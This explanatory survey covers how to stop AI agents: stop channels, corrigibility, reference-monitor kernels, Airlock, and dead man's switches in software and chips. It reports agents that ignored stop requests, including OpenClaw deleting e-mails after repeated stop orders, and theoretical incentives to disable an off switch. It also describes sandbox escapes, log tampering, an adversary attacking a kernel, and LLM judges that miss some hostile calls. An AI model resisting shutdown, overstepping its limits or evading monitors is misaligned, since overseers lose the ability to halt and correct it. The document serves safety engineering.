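# Dead man's switches and shutdown deference in AI systems: what they guarantee and what they cannot

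## What a stop channel is and what it would have to guarantee

A stop channel is everything between a person's decision to halt an AI system and the end of that system's effects on the world. It includes the button or command, the connection that carries the command, the software or hardware that acts on it, and whatever must still happen before the system's work stops. Stop channels have become a practical concern because of AI agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as an e-mail account or a payment service, with little human involvement. Broadly, designers can make an agent stoppable by building the channel so that the agent cannot tamper with it, or by trying to build an agent that leaves the channel alone.

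Suppose a small firm hands its accounts to such an agent, which reads invoices, writes to suppliers and pays bills from the firm's bank account. The bookkeeper sees that the agent has paid the same supplier four times, and she wants it to stop. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the agent has two parts. The model only produces requests to send an e-mail or make a payment, and a conventional program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, carries them out. So the bookkeeper can tell the model to stop, or she can block the program by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, which works whatever the model produces.

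Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, ran into this difference in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that an agent called OpenClaw, which had access to her inbox, tried to delete her e-mails although she had told it to seek approval, and that it continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. By her account, the agent had lost the instruction to seek approval during context compaction, when an agent program shortens the record of a long session. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ended the agent at the Mac mini on which it ran. It is unclear how many e-mails she lost. The database entry describes an attempt, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds, in a summary marked as AI-generated. One user's report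 is little evidence about agents in general, but the fault in this case was apparently that she could send messages to the model from her phone but could not end the program from there.

### The five links

For the bookkeeper's stop to succeed, five things have to hold:

1. Decision: someone entitled to stop the agent notices the trouble and decides to act.
2. Signal: the command reaches whatever should act on it.
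3. Mechanism: the program ceases to run, or loses its access.
4. Effect: everything the agent has set going ceases as well.
5. Non-interference: the agent has tampered with none of the other four.

The familiar reply that one can always pull the plug takes most of this for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it assumes people will identify the danger in time, can reach the components that pose it, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but a button supplies only a signal and perhaps a mechanism. Perez objects that the Act does not specify the decision link, meaning who may order the halt and on what evidence.

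The effect link is easy to overlook because once the agent has stopped, the shutdown seems complete. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) treats an action as done once it reaches the commit point, after which the tool cannot take it back on its own. An email reaches that point when the mail service accepts it for delivery, and a payment does when the request captures it. A transfer that the accounts agent has only drafted has not reached it. Other work may continue after the agent stops, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the examples of tasks the agent has passed to another agent, actions it has scheduled for later, and programs it has launched that run independently. No shutdown reliably reverses a change that the agent has already made in another organisation's system.

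Some engineers have begun to include the effect link in the specification of the stop command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) specifies that once the harness (the program around the model) accepts a stop, no tool should start, no new request should go to the model, every open request for human approval should lapse, and helper agents should stop and report who stopped them. Its tests support all of these for one harness, though one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found the cause.

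Non-interference differs from the other links because it is a condition on all of them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a sufficiently capable agent might consider doing about a shutdown button, and the examples roughly match the links in the chain. The agent might manipulate the programmers into not pressing the button (decision), physically prevent the press (signal), disable the shutdown code (mechanism), or build new agents that have no button (effect).

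A stop works only if all five links work, so it can fail often even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link worked 95 times in 100 and failures were independent, a stop would succeed about 77 times in 100. That estimate is too high if the agent interferes, because the agent can target the weakest link.

### Defaults, requests and halts

An agent with an off switch keeps running until a stop command arrives, so the payments continue if the connection drops or the bookkeeper is on holiday. A dead man's switch makes stopping the default by halting the system unless fresh authorization keeps arriving. The name comes from machines that run only while the operator keeps a hand or foot on a control. In software, the authorization may rest on a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals whose absence triggers a response, or on a license, a time-limited permission to run that lapses unless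 someone renews it. As a precedent, Perez describes a common configuration in process plants in which loss of power or signal drives the process to a defined safe state.

An agent or an accident can defeat an off switch's signal link by blocking one message. Because a dead man's switch stops the agent by default, the agent can defeat its link only by obtaining a valid authorization that nobody meant to give. But if each license lasts an hour, the accounts agent can go on paying for up to an hour after the last renewal, and a network fault on payday stops the wages. Stopping is also not always safe. Perez's plants have to be shut down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check.

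An agent's silence can also trigger activity that the person stopping it doesn't want. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. This dead man's switch starts activity instead of halting it, so whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first.

An instruction to stop can be a request, which the agent may obey or refuse, or a halt, which takes effect whatever the agent does. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested requests on agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The agents were given a harmless job, a read-only health check of a server, and after their first or second command they received a notice to stop. No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs, and they issued about two and a half further commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. In half the runs the notice appeared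 in a command's output, and no agent acknowledged it. In the other half it came as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it but kept working. In those 20 runs the signal link worked but the stop mechanism failed, because the mechanism relied entirely on the model's compliance.

In the same setup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs, so the zero result applies only to two models, both now old, and doesn't show that requests always fail. Munirathinam then placed an interceptor outside the model that ended the run when the stop notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% for requests alone on the same task. The perfect score is close to true by definition, since the interceptor ends the run itself, but the bookkeeper needs a stop that reliable, and requests did not provide it.

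A control's label does not show which of the two it provides. In its survey of agent software, *Airlock* (2026) quotes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, under which the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, a system attempts to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed". In both cases, ordinary software may leave the work running regardless of how the model behaves.

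### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Whether an agent honours a request, and whether it leaves the means of halting it alone, depends partly on its dispositions. The word for the wide version of the right disposition is corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, presented it as a new problem area in October 2014, when it released the *Corrigibility* paper with a short notice, MIRI's *New paper* (2014). An agent is corrigible, in the paper's phrase, if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Soares and colleagues give four conditions. A corrigible agent must at least:

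1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

They then took the shutdown button as a small test case and wrote five requirements for the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes and whose score the agent acts to maximize. The function should give the agent reason to shut down when the button is pressed, no reason to prevent a press, no reason to cause one, and reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They considered several candidate functions and found none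 that met all five requirements.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses a shorter list of requirements. The problem is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the third condition the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the first two. The third condition also matters in practice, because if the only stoppable agents developers can build are useless, some will build useful agents that do not stop.

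Thornley's three conditions require less than corrigibility does. An accounts agent could satisfy all three and still resist retraining. It could notice that the button's wiring had failed and stay silent, or mislead the bookkeeper about last month's totals, provided the lie had nothing to do with the button. It could also leave behind a helper program that ignores the button, which Soares and colleagues' fourth condition rules out. Theoretical work tends to treat helper programs as a detail. A forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, assumes that shutting down includes the agent's tools and "children", but treats this as "flavor text". For someone trying to stop payments, the effect link depends entirely on whether those programs stop too.

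*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) changes the list again. It replaces the button with a shutdown request made by any route. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. The versions share shutdown deference, which is the disposition to stop when an authorized person asks and not to obstruct the request.

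The usual explanation for why an agent would resist shutdown doesn't require an instinct for survival. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch the coffee. A sufficiently intelligent machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch becomes a step towards the coffee. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose finishing the task is worth V to the agent and being shut down is worth nothing. Let p be the chance that someone presses the button before the agent finishes, and let c be the value the agent loses by blocking the button for certain. Leaving the button alone yields (1 − p)V in expectation and blocking it yields V − c, so blocking is better whenever c is less than pV. For a task worth 100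 and a one-in-ten chance of a press, the agent gains by blocking the button if c is less than 10. If the designers make being off worth more than finishing, the incentive reverses and the agent gains by provoking a press, which is why Thornley's second condition forbids both blocking and provoking one.

"Worth" and "want" here describe how an agent acts and imply nothing about an inner life. The argument applies only to agents that can represent their own shutdown and influence whether it happens. Thornley contrasts MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with an imagined Robot that knows people could shut it down and has a way to prevent them. MuZero presumably has neither the knowledge nor the means, so whether it stops depends only on what people want, while whether Robot stops also depends on what Robot wants. Thornley has formalized the incentive in theorems, and Thorstad disputes how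 much it shows about catastrophic risk.

### Guarantees and the two families of design

A guarantee is a property that holds under stated assumptions. For example, Khan proposes a gate, a separate program that must admit each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, and that holds back those actions after someone cancels the run. This guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action with outside effects must first pass through the gate. If the accounts agent can also reach the bank with a second key left in a spreadsheet, that assumption fails. The guarantee is still true as stated, but the gate cannot stop payments made with that key. Formal proof does not remove such assumptions. The verification of Khan's gate covers a model of its core logic, and the evidence that the running code matches the model comes from testing, which found no mismatch in some twelve million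 operations.

This gate constrains the agent's reach, an approach that Conitzer, following an existing distinction, calls capability control. Its strictest form is a structural write-lock, which uses processes, permissions or hardware to leave the agent no means of changing its stop channel. Many such designs are also fail-closed, meaning they refuse action when the control is missing, broken or unreachable. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a test in which a system was set to work against its own controls. When the operator reduced the system's permitted autonomy to zero, the control refused every change the system tried to make to itself, including harmless ones. The paper claims this result only for the attacks in the test.

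The second family, which Conitzer calls motivational control, shapes the agent's preferences so that it has no reason to resist. The main assumption is that training has given the agent those preferences and that they persist in situations training never covered. Otherwise, a theorem showing that an agent with those preferences leaves the button alone doesn't help the bookkeeper.

The families disagree about which assumption is safer to rely on. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because an agent smarter than its designers may find a way around limits that looked solid to them. They compare restraint to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counter the heating coil. Perez draws nearly the opposite lesson from tests in which models resisted shutdown despite explicit instructions. Because training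 and instruction cannot reliably secure a stop, Perez argues, it must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A cautious firm would follow both pieces of advice, but the two positions conflict over which safeguard to trust when only one is available.

With either family, people still have to decide when to switch the agent off. Conitzer observes that an agent that lets people do this helps only if they judge well when to do it and then act on that judgment, and they may prefer to keep benefiting from the agent. The same holds for a perfect lock, because someone at the firm still has to look at the payments.

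## Placing the switch where the agent cannot change it

Suppose the firm's developers add a stop check to the accounts agent. Before each payment, a function in the agent's program looks up whether the bookkeeper has pressed stop, and cancels the payment if she has. Whether that is a halt or only a request depends on where the function runs. Many agents write and run short programs. If those programs run in the same process as the check, they share its memory and can change the check, so it works only as long as the agent leaves it alone. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, by Seth Dobrin and Lukasz Chmiel of ARYA Labs, makes the general point that whatever can influence an AI system's behaviour can reach any control inside that system's own process.

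A rule in the prompt gives even less protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control, so text in an invoice can override it, however careful the wording or the training. OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue could not stop from her phone, relied on such rules. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's source code in March 2026 and found that the program copied the agent's boundaries from a text file into the prompt at every call to the model. The program could also have the operating system isolate the agent, but only if the user switched that option on. Ge calls the text file a soft constraint because it works only through the model's interpretation of it.

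The main advantage of a structural write-lock is that it works without an explanation of why the agent acts as it does. The bookkeeper does not have to know whether the fifth payment comes from a misread invoice, a hostile instruction hidden in one, or a goal that training produced by accident. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps an agent's effects within a written contract for every sequence of actions the agent might propose. The proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies each one correctly. Those are assumptions about ordinary software, and engineers have much better ways of checking them than of checking what a model will do when told to stop.

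Dobrin and Chmiel go further and claim that their design makes the deployment corrigible, whatever the agent's incentives. This claim is too strong, because Soares and colleagues also require a corrigible agent to refrain from deceiving its programmers and to tell them when a safety measure breaks, and no lock can make it do either. A lock can supply only the non-interference link, and only for the part of the stop channel it covers.

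### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried mainly about malicious users with legitimate access, who could write programs to subvert the operating system that enforced the restrictions. An agent with permission to run code is in much the same position.

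The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

1. nobody can tamper with it;
2. the system always invokes it;
3. it is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

A Honeywell system of the time showed how easily a design can miss them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. To read or write anything outside that memory, the program called the operating system, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system ran. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which the panel thought far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

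Anderson also concluded that any program not subject to the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. So if the firm's payroll tool can pay people without passing the gate, it is part of the stop channel, and someone has to verify it as carefully as the gate.

A companion principle from the same period of computer security, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the accounts agent may pay only listed suppliers, an error in the list usually blocks a proper payment, and the supplier complains, whereas if it may pay anyone except listed suppliers, an error lets a bad payment through and perhaps nobody notices. Fail-closed designs apply the same reasoning to breakdowns.

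A reference monitor enforces whatever policy people give it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the concept does not determine which approvals or evidence should govern an action that an AI system proposes. Deciding this is the hard part of everyday operation, since someone has to define, for example, what counts as a proper payment. A stop is easier because the policy is to refuse every action from then on. The monitor does not have to judge individual actions, except where a shutdown has to follow a set order, as in Perez's process plants. Reference monitors may therefore suit shutdown better than oversight in general.

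A check outside the agent also needs complete mediation, and *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a language model makes a poor monitor because it still reads text that the agent controls. Ge tested five models as judges of an agent's tool calls, and they intercepted 93.0% to 98.5% of the calls that came from hostile instructions or poisoned documents. With malicious plug-ins, even the better-balanced judges intercepted only 75% to 94%. The attacks did not adapt to the judge. Such a judge is a useful filter, but the bookkeeper could not rely on a stop that lets several payments in a hundred through.

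### Four properties and the links they secure

Dobrin and Chmiel built a kernel that does much the same job as Khan's gate. They derive four properties for such a control and argue that each is necessary but none is sufficient alone. They see their contribution as applying all four together to AI agents, and do not claim to have invented any of them.

Process separation means that the kernel runs in its own process, so the agent can send it requests but cannot write to its code, settings, decision rules or stored data. This secures the non-interference link, as far as the mechanism is concerned. The kernel also has no command for adding new kinds of permission while it runs, because the developers fix that list when they compile it. Rules that have to change in daily use are kept in a second program, which accepts changes only from certain roles and within set limits. The restrictions on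 changing rules are therefore only as strong as the second program's protection, which the paper assumes.

The kernel must also sit on the only path to an action and approve or refuse the action before it takes effect. A halt then reaches the effect link, at least for actions that have not yet passed the kernel. The paper presents this as the main difference between its kernel and competing systems. In Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a design pattern from a community blog post, the decision is made outside the agent's process, but the agent's own software has to request it and then comply with it. The paper's kernel instead sits behind four checkpoints, from the network entrance to the individual tool call, and any of them can refuse an action. An automatic check rejects a deployment that lacks any one of them, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed them. These precautions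 are sensible because the kernel is on the only path only if people have set up the system that way, and a later section reports how often real set-ups leave another path open.

Once the kernel has approved an action, it can no longer control it. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps control for longer. It sits on the host machine where data enters and leaves, so it does not depend on the agent to declare what it is doing. It stages changes to stored data so that it can still discard them, and it delays messages to outside parties when it can, because they cannot be undone once sent. With such a monitor, the bookkeeper's halt could also discard any staged changes and delayed messages.

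Fail-closed behaviour works at two levels. For a single request, silence, an error or a reply with an invalid signature counts as a refusal. For the system as a whole, the rule is "no kernel, no agent", meaning that the agent does not start without a working kernel and stops taking consequential actions if it loses the kernel for longer than a short tolerance period. Dobrin and Chmiel build this into the start-up configuration by making the agent's process depend on the kernel's, so disabling the kernel also disables the agent. However, anyone who can overload the kernel can stop the firm's payments.

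This arrangement secures the mechanism link and the part of the signal link between the kernel and the agent. It does not secure the part between the bookkeeper and the kernel. If her stop command never arrives, the kernel is still running and reachable, so it keeps approving payments. To close that gap, the kernel's own permission to approve payments would have to expire.

Signed evidence held outside the system supports the decision link, because people need records they can trust to decide well. Every action the kernel allows adds an entry to an append-only log. The kernel signs each entry, and the operator signs the chain of entries with a second key that the kernel does not hold. Anyone with the operator's public key can recompute what the kernel should have decided and compare it with what it did decide, so a kernel corrupted into approving everything would leave a visible mismatch.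 By contrast, Ge found that OpenClaw kept its log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite it. The requirement covers only allowed actions, but a firm would want refused attempts in the log as well, since they are arguably the better warning that something is wrong.

### What the tests and proofs cover

ARYA Labs uses the kernel to govern one of its own systems. This program models an environment, and its research loop proposes and makes changes to the program's components. Because the working system holds confidential data, Dobrin and Chmiel ran their tests on an exact replica. The company tested its own kernel on its own system, with an adversary it had built. Outsiders can rerun the proofs and many other tests from the public code, but the results of this experiment come from the company's records. Dobrin and Chmiel had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack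 a live deployment.

The adversary's objective was to escape. It tried to rewrite the protected core, which included the policy, the levels of autonomy and the kernel itself, and mixed these attempts with harmless improvements elsewhere. Of its 1,000 attempted self-modifications, 704 targeted the core. The kernel refused all of these and allowed the other 296. In the kill-switch test described earlier, with permitted autonomy at zero, the kernel refused another 300 changes, 91 of which were harmless.

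A separate campaign of 6,240 authorization requests produced no successful bypass. The finished kernel handled 6,038 of them over a network connection, and the rest tested its decision logic in simpler settings. The 6,038 included 3,015 forged operator instructions, none of which worked. A genuine instruction worked until the kill switch was engaged, after which the kernel refused it too. The kill switch should take precedence, because otherwise an approval signed last week could still take effect after today's decision to halt.

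All of these results concern the kernel's verdicts. The paper does not confirm that an approved change then took effect. It describes the kill switch as an absolute halt, but the adversary must still have been running to send 300 more requests. The test is therefore good evidence that the kernel approves no self-modification while the switch is on, but it provides little evidence about the effect link, such as what happens to a payment that the kernel approved a second earlier.

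The 704 refusals also support a weaker conclusion than the perfect score suggests. Let p be the chance that an attempt on the core succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 704 fail is (1 − p)^704. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^704 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/704) ≈ 0.42%.

The usual shortcut, three divided by the number of trials, gives a bound of about 0.43%, or about 1% for the 300 trials under the kill switch. If the true rate were 0.43%, an agent that kept trying would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 160 attempts and about 99% within 1,000.

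The 0.43% bound is probably too pessimistic for the kinds of attempt that ARYA Labs tried. The kernel applies fixed rules, one of which refuses any change to the core without valid operator approval, so the true rate for those attempts may well be zero. The more serious problem is that the bound covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the 704, and ARYA Labs restricts the result to a fixed list of attack types. An agent that adapts chooses each attempt in response to the last failure, so its attempts come from a different population and the bound does not apply to them. A more capable agent, discussed in a later section, might also think of an attack type that is not on the list.

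Anderson made a similar point about the teams that tried to break into computers in the early 1970s. When such a team fails, he wrote, all one can say is that "the security state of the system is unknown". That is a little strict, since a skilled team's failure is some evidence of security, but it is not enough to certify a system. ARYA Labs had a milder form of this problem when it rewrote the kernel in a new programming language. The old and new versions gave matching output on 1,000 test requests, but after deployment, the first full comparison on the live system found nine differences that the sampled checks had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions.

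Proofs cover every input, but only for the part of the system they describe, as with Khan's gate. Dobrin and Chmiel give two. They checked the first with a program called Z3. It shows that, in a mathematical model of the gate, whenever a gate set to fail closed lets an action through, the kernel allowed it and no communication error occurred. They checked the second with a tool called Kani. It covers a function in the actual code of the circuit breaker, the component that blocks requests for a while after the kernel has been failing and then lets a single trial request through. The function takes three inputs, which can combine in only twelve ways, and the proof shows that it permits a request only in the intended cases.

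According to the paper, the proofs together establish its central safety claim. They establish the fail-closed behaviour, but only if the inputs are true, and the paper leaves open whether the circuit breaker still has accurate information about the kernel's state under heavy load. The code that checks signatures, evaluates policy and maintains the log has tests but no proof. Only a small part of the kernel has therefore had the complete analysis needed to meet the third requirement for a reference monitor.

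The design also depends on trusting the machine on which the agent runs, the network checkpoints and the systems that store the operator's keys. It rests on the untested assumption that the adversary cannot read the operator's signing key. The kernel does not prevent a person who legitimately holds that key from signing a harmful policy. The log would let others detect the misuse afterwards, and there is a prototype that requires several people to approve.

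### A lock that does not trust the machine

A team at Imperial College London and Microsoft designed *Airlock* to work without the first of those assumptions. The team was responding to a series of incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them, and in some cases disabled monitoring or altered logs. An agent that takes over its host machine may also take over any monitor that relies on that machine's operating system for protection.

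Airlock runs two virtual machines, or simulated computers, on one physical host. One runs the agent, and the other runs a supervisor, the program that enforces the user's policy. The processor keeps each machine's private memory closed to the other machine and to the host. The agent's machine has no usable network or disk of its own. It reaches files and the network only through two connections to the supervisor's machine, where the supervisor checks each request. These restrictions are meant to hold even if the agent gains complete control of its own virtual machine.

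The supervisor also keeps the user's passwords and keys. It gives the agent dummies and substitutes the real ones in requests it approves. An agent that found another way onto the network would have only the dummies, which limits the damage when complete mediation fails. This arrangement does not protect the stray bank key in the spreadsheet if the agent is allowed to read that file.

Airlock keeps its signed evidence in a ledger on an outside service, which accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Unlike the log that ARYA Labs requires, the ledger also records refused file requests. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded it, since nobody can undo a connection. If an attacker later captures the supervisor's machine as well, enforcement is lost, but the earlier record survives, except perhaps for the last few seconds of file accesses and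 some unencrypted traffic.

The design enforces rules about files and networks, but a policy that permitted nothing would act as a kill switch. Whoever controls the host can also suspend the agent, because the host decides when each of the two machines gets time on the processor, even though it cannot read their private memory. *Airlock* excludes such loss of service from its guarantees, but for the bookkeeper, the ability to suspend the agent would be a useful fallback.

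Airlock avoids relying on the host by relying instead on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine. That software includes a Linux kernel, which is much larger than the Honeywell operating system that Anderson's panel judged too large to analyse. The team would presumably answer that the agent can reach only a small part of it, through two narrow connections. This is a fair reply, but it means the lock is secure only if those connections handle hostile input correctly.

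Airlock is also further from ordinary use than the kernel. When the team built it, nobody could buy a processor with the Arm security features it needs, so they checked that it worked on an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates those features in software. Across twelve agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%, and the ledger added another 4%. This slowdown looks tolerable for an agent that pays invoices. The team's case for security rests on analysis rather than experiment. Airlock assumes less about its host than the kernel does, but it has not yet been tested against even the kind of home-made adversary that ARYA Labs used on its kernel.

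## Stopping by default: dead man's switches and expiring licenses

ARYA Labs' kernel and Airlock stop an agent only when someone tells them to. With a dead man's switch, the kernel's permission to approve payments would expire unless the bookkeeper renewed it, say each morning, so payments would stop if she fell ill.

Railways have long used dead man's switches in case the driver collapses. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver releases it. Many lawn mowers have a similar bar that cuts the engine when the user lets go. A train driver who faints may slump onto the pedal and keep it down, so vigilance devices require a fresh action at intervals, such as pressing a button, and brake the train if the driver misses one. Software designs mostly resemble the vigilance device, since nobody can hold down a key for as long as an agent runs.

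The simplest version for AI is a timer on the power supply. In one online proposal, the electricity for a cluster of AI chips flows through a switch on a mechanical timer, which cuts the power unless an operator resets it in time, for example once a week. An ordinary off switch works only if someone recognises the danger and gets a signal through while things are going wrong. The timer shuts the cluster down if nobody decides to reset it or the reset doesn't get through, so the cluster would lose power even if an agent had cut every line into the building.

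This advantage exists only when the trouble interrupts the renewals. If an agent misbehaves quietly and the operator keeps resetting the timer out of habit, someone still has to notice the problem. The proposal also concedes that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could realistically get around any switch people build, and it recommends the timer for the less capable systems that come first. That restriction is sensible but not quite enough, because the timer cuts power only to the chips wired to it. For the timer to stop even a less capable agent, the agent must be unable to copy itself to other machines.

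### Which way the heartbeat runs

Many systems already use heartbeats, but often the monitored system sends them rather than receives them, which does not help here. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way for AI agents to report their condition to a server. When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing for two and a half intervals (25 seconds for an agent with a ten-second interval), it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies whoever is watching. Waiting that long allows for one lost message and some network delay.

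The agent sends these heartbeats to the server to show that it is running. Missing heartbeats suggest that it has crashed or lost its connection, but the server does not stop it, and a disconnected agent may still be working normally. An agent can also keep sending heartbeats while its main work is stuck, so Gosmar and colleagues add an optional counter that goes up with each completed step. They acknowledge that a compromised agent can send heartbeats and false reports indefinitely. An operator can then revoke its permission to report, after which the server rejects its messages and lists it as unreachable, but the agent keeps its access to the bank.

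A dead man's switch over the agent needs a signal in the other direction, from a person to the mechanism that allows the agent to act. The signal shows that someone still consents, and if it doesn't arrive, for any reason, the agent stops. The accounts agent could send every heartbeat on time all day and still lose its access at nine the next morning if the bookkeeper did not renew it.

Who or what sends the signal also matters. Suppose the bookkeeper gets tired of the daily click and sets up a script to renew for her. Payments still stop if the signal stops, but the signal now shows only that the script is running, so payments will continue while she is ill. If the agent can start the script itself, the switch is useless. Like the stop check, the countdown has to run outside the agent's process.

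### An off-switch inside the chip

The most detailed design for such a switch puts the countdown into the circuits of the chips on which AI systems run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, and refuses to perform it without recent authorization. It works as follows:

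1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero, so the chip starts out locked.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, who might be a regulator.
3. If the authorizer agrees, it signs a license for that nonce with a private key, which it keeps away from the chip.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
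5. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip until a new license arrives.

An old license can't be reused, because each license works for only one nonce and the block will use a different one next time. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a one in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier licenses. The chip also holds no secret worth stealing, since the public key can't be used to forge licenses.

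Petrie chose default-off because an off signal can't reliably reach a chip whose location is unknown and which may be shielded and offline. Under the license design, a thief needs a valid signature, which is very hard to produce without the private key. An AI agent that had taken over all the software around the chip would face the same difficulty. It could block or delay the messages that carry licenses, but that would only hasten its own shutdown. Because the design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, it gives a stronger write-lock than a timer in ordinary software.

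Petrie argues that having thousands of blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage in computer security, which is needing to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time. An attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

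The argument works against an attacker who has to alter each block physically. It is weaker against a design flaw, because anyone who finds a flaw in one block can use it to open all the identical ones. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. Redundancy also makes accidental stops more likely. If each block failed to accept a valid license once in a million times, about 1% of renewals on a chip with 10,000 blocks would leave at least one block locked, which can spoil the whole computation. The chip would need enough allowance left to try again.

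A license in this design expires when the chip has used up its allowance of operations, not after a set time, so an idle chip keeps its allowance for as long as the power stays on. An authorizer who stops issuing licenses therefore limits how much more the chip can compute, but not when. That may be good enough for controlling the training of a large model, which takes an enormous amount of computation. It would be a poor way to stop an agent that needs only a few seconds of computation to do harm and can wait a month to use them.

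### Firmware licenses and the state of the work

A cheaper version would use existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes offline licensing through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each license names one chip, has a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's operations. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, records the serial number so that nobody can use the license twice, and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

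"Offline" means that the chip can check a license without connecting to the regulator. This is convenient for owners, but it also lets them stockpile licenses. An owner with ten unused licenses of that size could keep a chip running for almost two months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that the owner has used up the old licenses before granting more. The 2025 design is better protected against stockpiling because nobody can obtain a license for a nonce that the block has not yet generated. An owner could still request several licenses in a row and add up the allowances, so the authorizer would have to keep count.

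Memory can also limit how short a firmware license may be. The safest place to record used licenses is a set of fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one per license, each license must cover at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years. A chip without enough secure memory could instead send a fresh random number with each request for approval, as the security blocks do.

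At the start of 2024, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a similar arrangement in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The report recommends operating licenses for AI chips in data centres, enforced by a dedicated security module. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's later design uses thousands of small checks instead of one module. A single module is easier to build and to enclose in tamper-proof packaging, but an attacker who gets past it controls the chip. CNAS saw firmware licenses as a first stage for exported chips, followed by hardware that shows signs of tampering and eventually by hardware that resists it.

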